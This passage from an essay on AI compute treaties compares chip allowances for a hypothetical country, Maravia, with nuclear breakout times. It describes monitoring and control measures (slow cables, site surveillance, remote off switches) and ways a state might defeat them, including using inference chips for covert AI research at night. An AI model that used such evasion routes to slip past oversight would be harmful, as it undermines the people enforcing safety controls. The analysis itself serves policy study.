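| 16 | Largest unmonitored cluster in MIRI's draft | 2 years | 200 years |
| 940 | Maravia's hospitals and government | 12 days | 3.4 years |
| 4,700 | Maravia's present need | 2.5 days | 8 months |
| 50,000 | Default ceiling in the diffusion rule | 6 hours | 23 days |
| 94,000 | Maravia's projected need | 3 hours | 12 days |

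These times assume that Maravia's engineers know how to train such a model and can use all their chips together without failures. Even so, a year's warning of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would require limiting Maravia to 32 chips, too few for a useful national allowance. For a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the limit would be about 3,200 chips, still fewer than Maravia needs now by the higher estimate. A run of either size would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 is roughly enough for a bomb.

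MIRI's draft therefore relies on controlling how people use the chips. Training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could require Maravia to link its chips with slow cables, so that it would have to rewire the data centre before training a large model. They could also watch the site continuously or install a remote off switch for the chips. The time available to respond would then depend on how long Maravia needed to defeat these controls and how soon someone noticed. If the controls worked, allowing Maravia 94,000 chips under them might be safer than allowing it 4,700 unmonitored chips.

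*AI breakout time* proposes a stricter approach. It calls for at least two to three years between the most capable permitted AI and a gravely dangerous one, maintained by adjusting which models and how many chips are permitted. The more capable the models already in use, the fewer chips anyone could hold. Maravia's allowance could then fall because a foreign company had released a better model, even though Maravia's hospitals had as many patients as before. As in the 2015 agreement, the desired warning time would determine the permitted capacity, and civilian need would have to fit within it.

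Even perfect control of training might not be enough. An AI model can do research on better AI while it runs on chips meant only for inference, whereas uranium in a working reactor is not making a bomb. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that monitoring inference would be harder than detecting training. In September 2026 *AI breakout time* predicted that GPT-6 would drastically speed up such research. If so, Maravia could defeat the purpose of the treaty without a forbidden training run, by having the models on its hospital chips do AI research at night.
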